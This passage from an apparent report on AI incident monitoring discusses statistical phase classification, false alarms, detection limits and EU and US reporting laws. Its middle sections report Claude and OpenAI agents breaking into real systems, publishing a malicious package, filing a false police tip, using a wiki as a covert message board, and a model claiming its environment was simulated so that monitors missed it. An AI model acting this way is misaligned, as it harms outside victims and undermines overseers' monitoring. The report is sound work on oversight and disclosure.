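The two sources barely agree. Their monthly counts have a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean that they move together perfectly. Allowing two months for slow news coverage raises it only to 0.20. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, is therefore

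(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

or barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of those months, while California had a collision in every one, so the phases could match in at most 39. But they differed in two-thirds of those as well.

News reports can mislead, as they did with the robotaxi company Cruise. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the risk score in the incident database rose slightly over the following six months, because the suspension brought a burst of press coverage.

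Dividing the incident count by miles driven helps, but the available mileage covers only December 2020 to November 2024. In that time the database recorded 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The count was roughly flat and the rate drifted down, though the decline could easily be chance. The rate is inflated because some of the incidents happened outside California, while the mileage excludes miles driven there.

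The researchers declare "rapid expansion" for February 2025, the last month in the data. They attribute this to more cars on the road, not to worse driving, and forecast a return to "endemic mitigated". But they also write that driverless cars have not clearly entered any of the last four phases, which include rapid expansion, so the declaration is tentative at best.

An overlapping team uses simpler categories in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. These depend on two trends between one period and the next:

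| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data can't establish both trends, the type is "unclassifiable". For driverless cars, the team used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. These rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles, so this type is "mitigating".

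The mileage for 2025 is uncertain. The team scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, and sources put Waymo's share of the industry at either 49% or 68%. If it was 68%, the cars drove about 137 million miles and the rate was about 7.5, still lower than in 2024.

Driverless cars can be in "rapid expansion" on one scale and "mitigating" on the other, because the first label mainly reflects the number of incidents and the second the number per mile. A city needs the first to decide how many crash investigators to hire, and the second to decide whether to renew a company's permit.

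### Deepfakes

The deepfake study covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so as a proxy the researchers added up the stars on the eight leading deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date, so 1,000 stars from four years ago count as 250.

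This measures interest among programmers, which may not reflect how much the tools are used. People can make deepfakes with a phone app without visiting GitHub, and one person with one tool can make thousands of them.

Incident counts stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. After the researchers adjusted for exposure and media attention, their changepoint search placed the break earlier, in March 2022. The risk score then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline for 43 months and did not return to its earlier level. The researchers classify this period as "endemic unmitigated" on a simplified, three-phase version of the scale.

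The change from a quiet period to a busier one held up in every test, but its date is less certain. The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix attributes a surge in 2023 to Roop, which is too late to explain the break. Repeating the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months for the stars put the break in February 2022 twice and in September 2021 once.

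A positive score means only that there were more incidents than expected. The score also doesn't measure the amount of harm, because the expected count already includes a curve that can rise over time, and a steady growth in danger would become part of that curve.

### Why the researchers want expert panels

Because agreement with the DMV record was near chance, the researchers concluded that models applied to an incident database can't determine a phase on their own. They propose that a panel of experts decide the phase, using the models as one input.

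*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* shows how this could work through a close reading of the vehicle reports. The reading excluded the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and focused on California. It looked for signs that companies were putting more cars on the road or withdrawing them. Waymo's first incident was in February 2016. Cruise's expansion became visible in June 2022, and the company withdrew its cars after the October 2023 accident. According to the paper, this reading found phase boundaries that the statistics had missed.

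That is much weaker evidence for experts than the DMV comparison is against the models. The readers wrote the paper that contains the DMV results, so they weren't an independent panel and may have known what to look for. They also didn't calculate a kappa for their own judgements. They assumed that no company makes its cars more dangerous, so that risk depends only on miles driven. A bad software update, which a monitoring system ought to catch, would break this assumption.

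Still, the Cruise case is a reason to have someone read the reports. A person would notice that the articles were about a company that had stopped driving, which a count of articles doesn't show. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026), one of the researchers, concluded that nowcasting is "possible! But also super hard".

A panel can also judge whether anyone is able to act on a phase. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests within days, and regulators knew which company to contact. No company can recall a deepfake tool that users have copied thousands of times. The same phase may therefore justify a recall for self-driving cars and pressure on the platforms that host the videos for deepfakes.

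### The denominator problem

Driverless cars are an unusually easy case because the law requires companies to count both crashes and miles. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of such counts elsewhere the most important unsolved measurement challenge in AI governance. For instance, nearly all large American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

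In healthcare, people would first have to agree on what to count. Santoro considers three candidates:

- every output of an AI model, including those that no clinician sees
- every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation
- every patient encounter in which an AI system is active

Suppose a hospital has 10 harmful events in 20,000 encounters, and its software produces 1 million outputs. The rate is 500 per million encounters or 10 per million outputs. If an update doubles the software's total outputs by adding background ones, the rate per output halves, although nothing has changed for patients. Using decisions as the denominator avoids this, but most health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. An overall rate can also fall while the rate for one group of patients rises, so Santoro wants separate denominators by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

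A proxy can sometimes be used when direct data are missing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* combines OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use to study Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimated number of these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to 33%. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's count for the same harm jumped from 2 to more than 10,000 because of composite entries.

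The category is "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more bad conversations than the year before. This rating is uncertain because the calculation assumes that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the team gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

Three of the five cases the team worked through in detail were unclassifiable: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that fewer than one in twenty fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer bureau, and nobody knows how many people saw a fake video and ignored it.

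The numerator is incomplete too. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the database represents "public incidents", meaning those covered by the popular or research press. "No evidenced occurrence" may therefore mean only that the press has not reported a case.

### Thresholds and severity

Small choices about thresholds can change the phase. In the vehicle data, the average month has 0.62 incidents and the variance is 0.75. A month with a single incident therefore has a risk score of

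(1 − 0.62) / √0.75 ≈ 0.44

That month is endemic unmitigated if "high" starts at 0.3, unless the trend is rising, but endemic mitigated if "high" starts at 0.5. When the researchers tested different thresholds, moving to 0.5 relabelled 26 months and cut the share of unmitigated months from 30% to 10%. They give 0.3 as their threshold, but their published results show a 10% share, which matches a threshold of 0.5.

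For deepfakes, the months since March 2022 are "endemic unmitigated" on the three-phase scale and "endemic mitigated" on the six-phase scale. If the changepoint search divides the series into five segments instead of three, February to September 2025 becomes "rare mitigated". Those months averaged 13.2 incidents, the most of any segment, but the GitHub proxy had grown so much that the risk score was close to the long-run average. The researchers say they haven't validated the number of phases beyond these two cases and suggest that fewer might work better.

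The phases also give every incident equal weight, whether it is a demonstration video or a fraud that costs millions. For vehicles, the researchers tried adding severity, using four levels named like those on the MIT scale. They found 33 incidents at "negligible", 39 at "minor", 3 at "substantial" and none at "severe", which leaves 96% in the two lowest levels. The ratings come from a field for national security impact, not injuries. A navigation app's error during a wildfire is rated "substantial", while the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber death of 2018 are both rated lower.

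The researchers weighted the severity levels 1, 3, 10 and 50, which gives the 75 incidents a total of 180. Regrading the two fatal crashes as "severe" would make them more than a third of the new total. The weighted series rises slightly over time while the plain count is flat, which the researchers take as a possible sign that incidents are becoming more serious. The signal is weak because only three incidents are rated above "minor". The researchers recommend a validated scale such as KABCO, which runs from death (K) to property damage only (O) and would at least separate fatal crashes from minor ones.

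## False reassurance and premature alarm

Whether a grade is falsely reassuring or premature depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how the event turns out. In the invented case, the company was right to escalate on Tuesday, when the chance of a break-in was 17%. The alarm was not premature, even if an examination of the server later shows that nobody broke in and many people will call it a false alarm. A company that ignored the same 17% chance would have given false reassurance even if there was no break-in.

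Weather forecasters use "false alarm" differently, for any warning that no event follows. By that definition, about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Suppose taking shelter is worthwhile when the chance of a tornado is at least 10%, and forecasters issue warnings when it is 25%. No tornado will follow three out of four warnings, but every warning will have been justified. A false-alarm rate therefore can't show that forecasters warn too readily unless someone compares it with the threshold for taking shelter.

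### The argument for waiting

Someone who wants to avoid premature alarm could argue as follows:

1. Early reports are often wrong.
2. False alarms erode trust, so people respond less to the next warning.
3. Waiting for confirmation costs little.
4. Therefore, a grade should cover only what investigators have confirmed.

People can make this argument in good faith, and each premise is true of some incidents. But the conclusion holds only if all three premises are true of the same incident and readers understand that "nothing confirmed" doesn't mean "nothing happened".

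### Which way early reports are wrong

Anthropic's account of its own incidents in 2026 is a good test of the first premise, because the company published it twice. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three it found. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

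Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

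Anthropic later published a longer assessment, which changed the account in several ways:

| | 30 July 2026 | Later assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Date of the earliest | April | January |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than to misalignment | The models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |
| The research model's decision to stop | Consistent with newer models behaving better | Possibly luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns |

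All four changes made the episode look worse. To check the explanation, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

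Anthropic has revised another grade upwards. Its first Risk Report, in February, rated the risk from its models as "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates that month's risk as "low" because the report overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models.

Early reports can also overstate harm. The forecasts of deaths from H1N1 in 2009 were far too high. But counts of known incidents usually grow as people search more records, so a first count is more likely to be too low. First explanations have no similar tendency to err in one direction. Anthropic's was too kind to its models, whereas a hostile outsider's might have been too harsh.

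The first premise is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because using only confirmed facts puts the grade at the bottom of the plausible range, which is no more accurate than putting it at the top.

### Whether false alarms erode trust

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to compare deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that similar tornadoes hurt more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

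Those effects are large, but the study didn't directly measure whether people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the regression didn't control for.

Later surveys had mixed results. In one, people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But the actual ratio didn't predict how many false alarms people thought there had been, which is odd if false alarms discourage action by making people distrust warnings. Four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, published in 2019, found that the county's ratio had no effect on whether people took shelter. Residents who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. These surveys rely on what people say they did or would do, so they don't refute the casualty figures, but the size of the effect is very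 uncertain.

Forecasters shouldn't necessarily warn less, even if the effect is as large as Simmons and Sutter estimated, because warnings also save lives. After the weather service installed a new radar network, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths per tornado were 45% lower. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to have fewer false alarms.

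All this applies only loosely to AI incidents. A family responding to a tornado warning spends half an hour in the basement, while a security team responding to an AI alert may have to search a month of logs, so the team could lose patience sooner.

Late disclosure also damages trust. In October 2026, the Philadelphia police learned that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip about a homicide in July. A spam filter had caught the tip, so it did no known harm, but the department still called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

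### The American terrorism colours

People can also lose trust in alerts that give too little information. In March 2002, the US government introduced a terrorism threat scale with five colours: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). In nine years, the national level never fell below yellow. Officials raised it to orange several times and used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from the United Kingdom. After that, they kept air travel at orange until the system ended in 2011.

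By 2010, the alert level at airports had been orange every day for almost four years, so a traveller who saw it learned nothing new. Travellers couldn't tell from the colour what the threat was or what they should do about it. Orange alerts also cost cities money. In March 2003, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending nearly $70 million a week on extra security because of the Iraq war and the orange alert.

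This was more a failure of design than of judgement about the evidence. Officials may have had good reasons each time they raised the level, but lowering it meant taking responsibility for saying that the danger had passed, while leaving it alone required no decision.

In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had only two kinds of alert: "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert was to describe the threat, recommend steps and expire on a set date unless officials decided to extend it. By December 2015 the department had not issued any alerts, so it added a "bulletin" for more general threats. Bulletins also expire, but for the next few years the department replaced them about every six months. Officials have to look at an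 alert again when it is due to expire, but they can still fall into the habit of renewing it.

### What waiting cost in 2026

Waiting costs little if better evidence will arrive soon and nobody is exposed in the meantime. That was true of asteroid 2024 YR4, which could not hit anything before 2032. It was much less true of these AI cases from 2026:

| Event | When it happened | When the company found it | When outsiders learned of it |
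| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | September |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | Victims from 27 July, public on 30 July |
| A Claude model filed 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | Late September | October |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police on 7 October, public on 9 October |
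| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the news report, according to unnamed employees | September |

Most of the delay in the Anthropic cases came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. The company discovered it after 72 days and told the police nine days later. A rule about how quickly to publish a grade would have affected only those last nine days. To shorten the first 72 days, the company would have had to read its transcripts sooner.

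The wiki case was different because people at OpenAI apparently knew. Fortune (2026) writes that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted in a statement that such incidents needed more transparency.

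*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa applications, which did little damage because the State Department processed none of them. But the two victims of the break-ins that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. Until somebody told them, they had no reason to change the stolen passwords or look for other intruders who had used the same weakness.

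Evidence can also be lost before victims learn of a breach. A security executive writes in TechRadar that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. Anthropic told the first victims on 27 July, 88 to 117 days after an event in April, so a victim with ordinary settings might already have deleted the record of how the model got in. According to the same article, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

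These delays may be typical. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. The true median is probably longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

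The third premise therefore fails when an incident exposes outsiders. A team can still wait a day to learn whether an event was real, but under the cost-loss rule it should first ask the exposed parties to save their logs.

### "No danger" in L'Aquila

A grade limited to confirmed facts can mislead people, although the argument for waiting assumes it won't. Officials are often under pressure to say there is nothing to fear when they have not yet confirmed anything.

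Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. On 31 March, the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government, met there to discuss them. DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* reports that Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told the public there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

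The reassurance was false when he gave it, whether or not an earthquake followed. A swarm of small earthquakes makes a large one more likely in the following days, although the chance usually stays low. Small shocks also release far too little energy to make a city safe. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take some 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. He could honestly have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, that the swarm had made it somewhat more likely, and that nobody could rule it out.

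Prosecutors argued that the statement had persuaded people to sleep indoors that night. In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, wrote that they had taken part uncritically in a "media operation", according to Physics World. In a wiretapped call, Guido Bertolaso, the head of the department, had called the meeting a "media move" to calm the public (Rosen, 2014). A court later acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial.

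On appeal in 2014, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and the deaths (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* covers the hearings). The judges acquitted all six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to the country's geophysics institute, INGV. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

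The final outcome treated the scientists differently from the official who had made the reassuring statements. The case also shows why criminal courts are a poor way to police grades. Without the earthquake there would have been no trial, although the statement would have been equally wrong. If officials are punished only for reassurance that ends in disaster, they have a reason to raise alarms that the evidence doesn't support.

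### What "none observed" can show

Companies often reassure people by reporting that they have looked and found nothing. How much this is worth can be calculated.

A developer who runs an agent 300 times and sees no unauthorised action can rule out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no unauthorised action would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the upper limit on the rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

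This assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer ran each of 10 tasks 30 times, and the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, there are only 10 independent results. The upper limit is then 26%.

The 1% limit also assumes that the developer notices every unauthorised action. If the monitor catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%, and if it catches a tenth, the limit is about 10%. Detection rates also matter when a team searches for one suspected break-in. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a real break-in, finding nothing cuts the odds that one happened to a tenth of what they were. If it had only a 10% chance, the odds stay at nine-tenths of their earlier value, so the team has learned almost nothing.

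Anthropic's July report describes three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, which is easy to misread as six incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs. Counting runs gives a rate of one in 23,501, but the four attacks are hardly independent. It is safer to count three incidents, which gives a rate of about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 6.

Even that range is hard to interpret. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents all happened in one outside partner's exercises, where the connection was open. If only 600 runs had been misconfigured in this way, six bad runs would be 1% of them. When the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in the test described earlier, the agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The two tests used different tasks and counted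 different things, but the gap shows how much a low rate can depend on which runs are counted in the denominator.

Detection was the bigger problem. Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of these runs contained the January incident.

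Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". This is much better evidence than the first search, and it covered so many records that sampling error hardly matters. The main uncertainty is the share of incidents the search would catch. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The investigators also knew about the four when they designed the search, so finding them again was an easy test.

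The worst incidents may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. The company's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. A developer that reports "none observed" should therefore say which monitor it used and how many planted incidents that monitor caught in a test.

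### Who gains from a low or high grade

A developer that grades its own incidents has reasons to grade low, since a high grade may drive away customers, worry investors and lead regulators to intervene. Anthropic was weeks from filing to sell shares to the public when it disclosed the visa applications and other cases in October 2026. It wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). That may well be accurate, but readers can't check it because Anthropic's report did not name the affected organisations, at the request of some of them.

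A subtler example is the July post's list of four differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, all of which favour Anthropic. Anthropic's later assessment weakened two of them: the claim about an operational failure and the credit for the newest model's decision to stop. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company with several plausible explanations and little time will find the most favourable one easy to believe.

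Still, Anthropic began the search without being told to, published the transcript that worried it most, and made its second assessment harsher than its first. Developers can also gain from high severity grades. A severe incident can make a model sound powerful, and Anthropic cites the difficulty of alignment as one reason it supports a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI.

Outsiders have their own reasons to rate incidents as severe. Evaluators get more attention for a frightening result, and rivals benefit when a competitor looks careless. Companies that sell security for AI agents do better if buyers think agents are dangerous. Manifold, which compiled the ledger of 59 incidents, is one such company. The executive in TechRadar, whose company also sells security, counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions from four developers but thought the real number was over 80.

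The press has an incentive too. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covered the same October report that Anthropic summed up as "minimal real-world impact". The headline is defensible because the agents had exploited basic software flaws to run commands and some of the websites belonged to governments. Anthropic's phrase is also defensible because it describes the damage rather than what the agents did.

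### Remedies

An organization that grades incidents can check its old grades against what investigators eventually established. Weather services have done this for decades, which is why they have false-alarm ratios to study. It is also a large part of why forecasters' rain probabilities are well calibrated. AI companies could start with fairly few cases. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 incidents a 1% chance of being serious, and two turn out to be serious. If the 1% had been right, the chance of at least two would have been under 2%, so the developer is almost certainly grading too low. The check works only if someone finds out what really happened, including in cases the developer graded low and would otherwise never revisit.

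The strongest evidence on outside raters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit. In an experiment, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and sometimes had a second team check their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it suggests that an outside rater is of limited use if the company being rated picks and pays the rater.

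Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, and the first agreement lasts only eight weeks, though both sides can extend it. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress have asked the company to publish METR's findings in full. Otherwise, readers would have to trust Anthropic's summary of them.

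Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing the reasons for each change makes grades more accurate, but it does let readers catch errors, as they can by comparing Anthropic's two accounts. Current practice falls far short of this. Manifold found that only 24% of the incidents in its ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A developer that writes its own framework may improve its reports, but that won't make them comparable with other developers' reports.

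The American terrorism alerts are a precedent for expiry dates, but not evidence that they work, since the department issued so few alerts under the new rules. The designer of an AI incident scale also has to decide what happens to a grade when it expires. If it falls to the lowest level, a company can lower a grade by doing nothing, so an expired grade should be marked "out of date" instead.

**A "not yet assessed" level** would have suited the invented company on Monday, when its only honest options were to guess or to write "level 1" for harm that nobody had looked for. The Red List of threatened species has long had similar labels, marking some species as "not evaluated" and others as "data deficient". Borgelt and colleagues (2022) used a model to estimate that 56% of data-deficient species were threatened, compared with 28% of species with enough data. Ungraded incidents can likewise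 be more serious than graded ones, and people who treat a missing grade as a low one will often be wrong.

A company can also use the "not yet assessed" label to put off grading awkward cases. It could avoid this by setting a deadline and a minimum response for the label, for example "not yet assessed; logs saved; affected parties told; first grade due on Thursday".

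## When an AI incident must be escalated under current rules

A company that marks an incident "not yet assessed" can choose its own deadline for a first grade, but some laws set one. Most of these laws have a single *escalation threshold* instead of a graded scale. This is the point at which a company must report an incident to an authority, and there is sometimes a second threshold for urgent cases. A company has no duty to report an incident that falls just below the threshold.

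### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the reporting rules for providers of high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or dispatching ambulances, and safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. A provider has to tell the national authority as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date depends on the type of harm:

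| What happened | Days after the provider becomes aware |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law affecting people in several countries | 2 |
| A death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

These deadlines depend more on urgency than on severity. A hundred deaths have the same deadline as one, and a power failure must be reported sooner than a death, presumably because the failure can spread while the authorities wait for the report.

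Providers also have to decide what counts as "serious". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified the difficulty of judging this consistently as a key issue. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

It is unclear when Article 73 took effect. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, left that date in place for Article 73 while postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

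Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the reporting duty for some regulated products as applicable since August 2026. But Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, describes the high-risk rules as not yet live. Hennis is probably right in practice, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little effect until the law determines which systems are high-risk.

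The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the power to fine these companies began only a year later, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and others have signed, sets the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run it. A company must therefore report stolen weights even if no one has yet used them to do harm.

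Some events still fall below both thresholds. When OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board, nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and any property damage was slight. Hennis concludes that the AI Act would not have required a report, though no regulator has ruled on this. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

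The company in the invented case would probably have nothing to report under the AI Act either, because an agent that updates software isn't normally a high-risk system. If the agent had copied customer records, EU data protection law would usually require a report within 72 hours. That law applies to leaks of personal data whether or not AI caused them.

### California and New York

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers have to report four kinds of *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

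- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in harm such as death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception is the only item on the list that doesn't require harm, but deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

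Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law therefore has two thresholds, one for severity and one for urgency.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered some events that caused no harm, such as a theft of model weights that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature later agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

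### What happens after the first report

Suppose an ambulance arrives late and a patient dies, and the provider of the dispatch system suspects a software fault. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider will have at most ten days to report the death, but Article 73 allows it to send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The first report might list one death, a suspected link to the system and an unknown cause. Three weeks later, the provider might find from the logs that the driver had misread a correct address, or that the same fault had delayed 40 other ambulances.

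The complete report would then work as a re-rating, downwards in the first case and upwards in the second, but Article 73 sets no deadline for it and gives the provider no severity level to change. The provider must investigate without delay and must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause.

The Code of Practice is stricter than California law about follow-up reports. Companies that signed it agreed to update their reports on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend the report but doesn't have to.

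All these procedures begin only after a company decides that an event crossed the threshold. If it decides on the first day that the event was minor, authorities receive no report to question later. New evidence of serious harm would still create a duty to report, and monitoring under EU rules may uncover such evidence. But the AI laws set no date for reopening a case that a company has closed as minor.

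### What banks have to do

EU financial firms work under more detailed rules, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers failures of computer systems in general, including AI. Gomez and colleagues regard its thresholds as a practical middle way between the AI Act's vague terms and SB 53's very high numbers:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
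- a duration of more than 24 hours
- an impact on at least two EU member states
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

An incident that affects critical services is generally "major" if it crosses at least two thresholds. A malicious break-in that may lead to data losses is enough by itself. The thresholds cover several dimensions of an incident, but the final classification is only major or not major.

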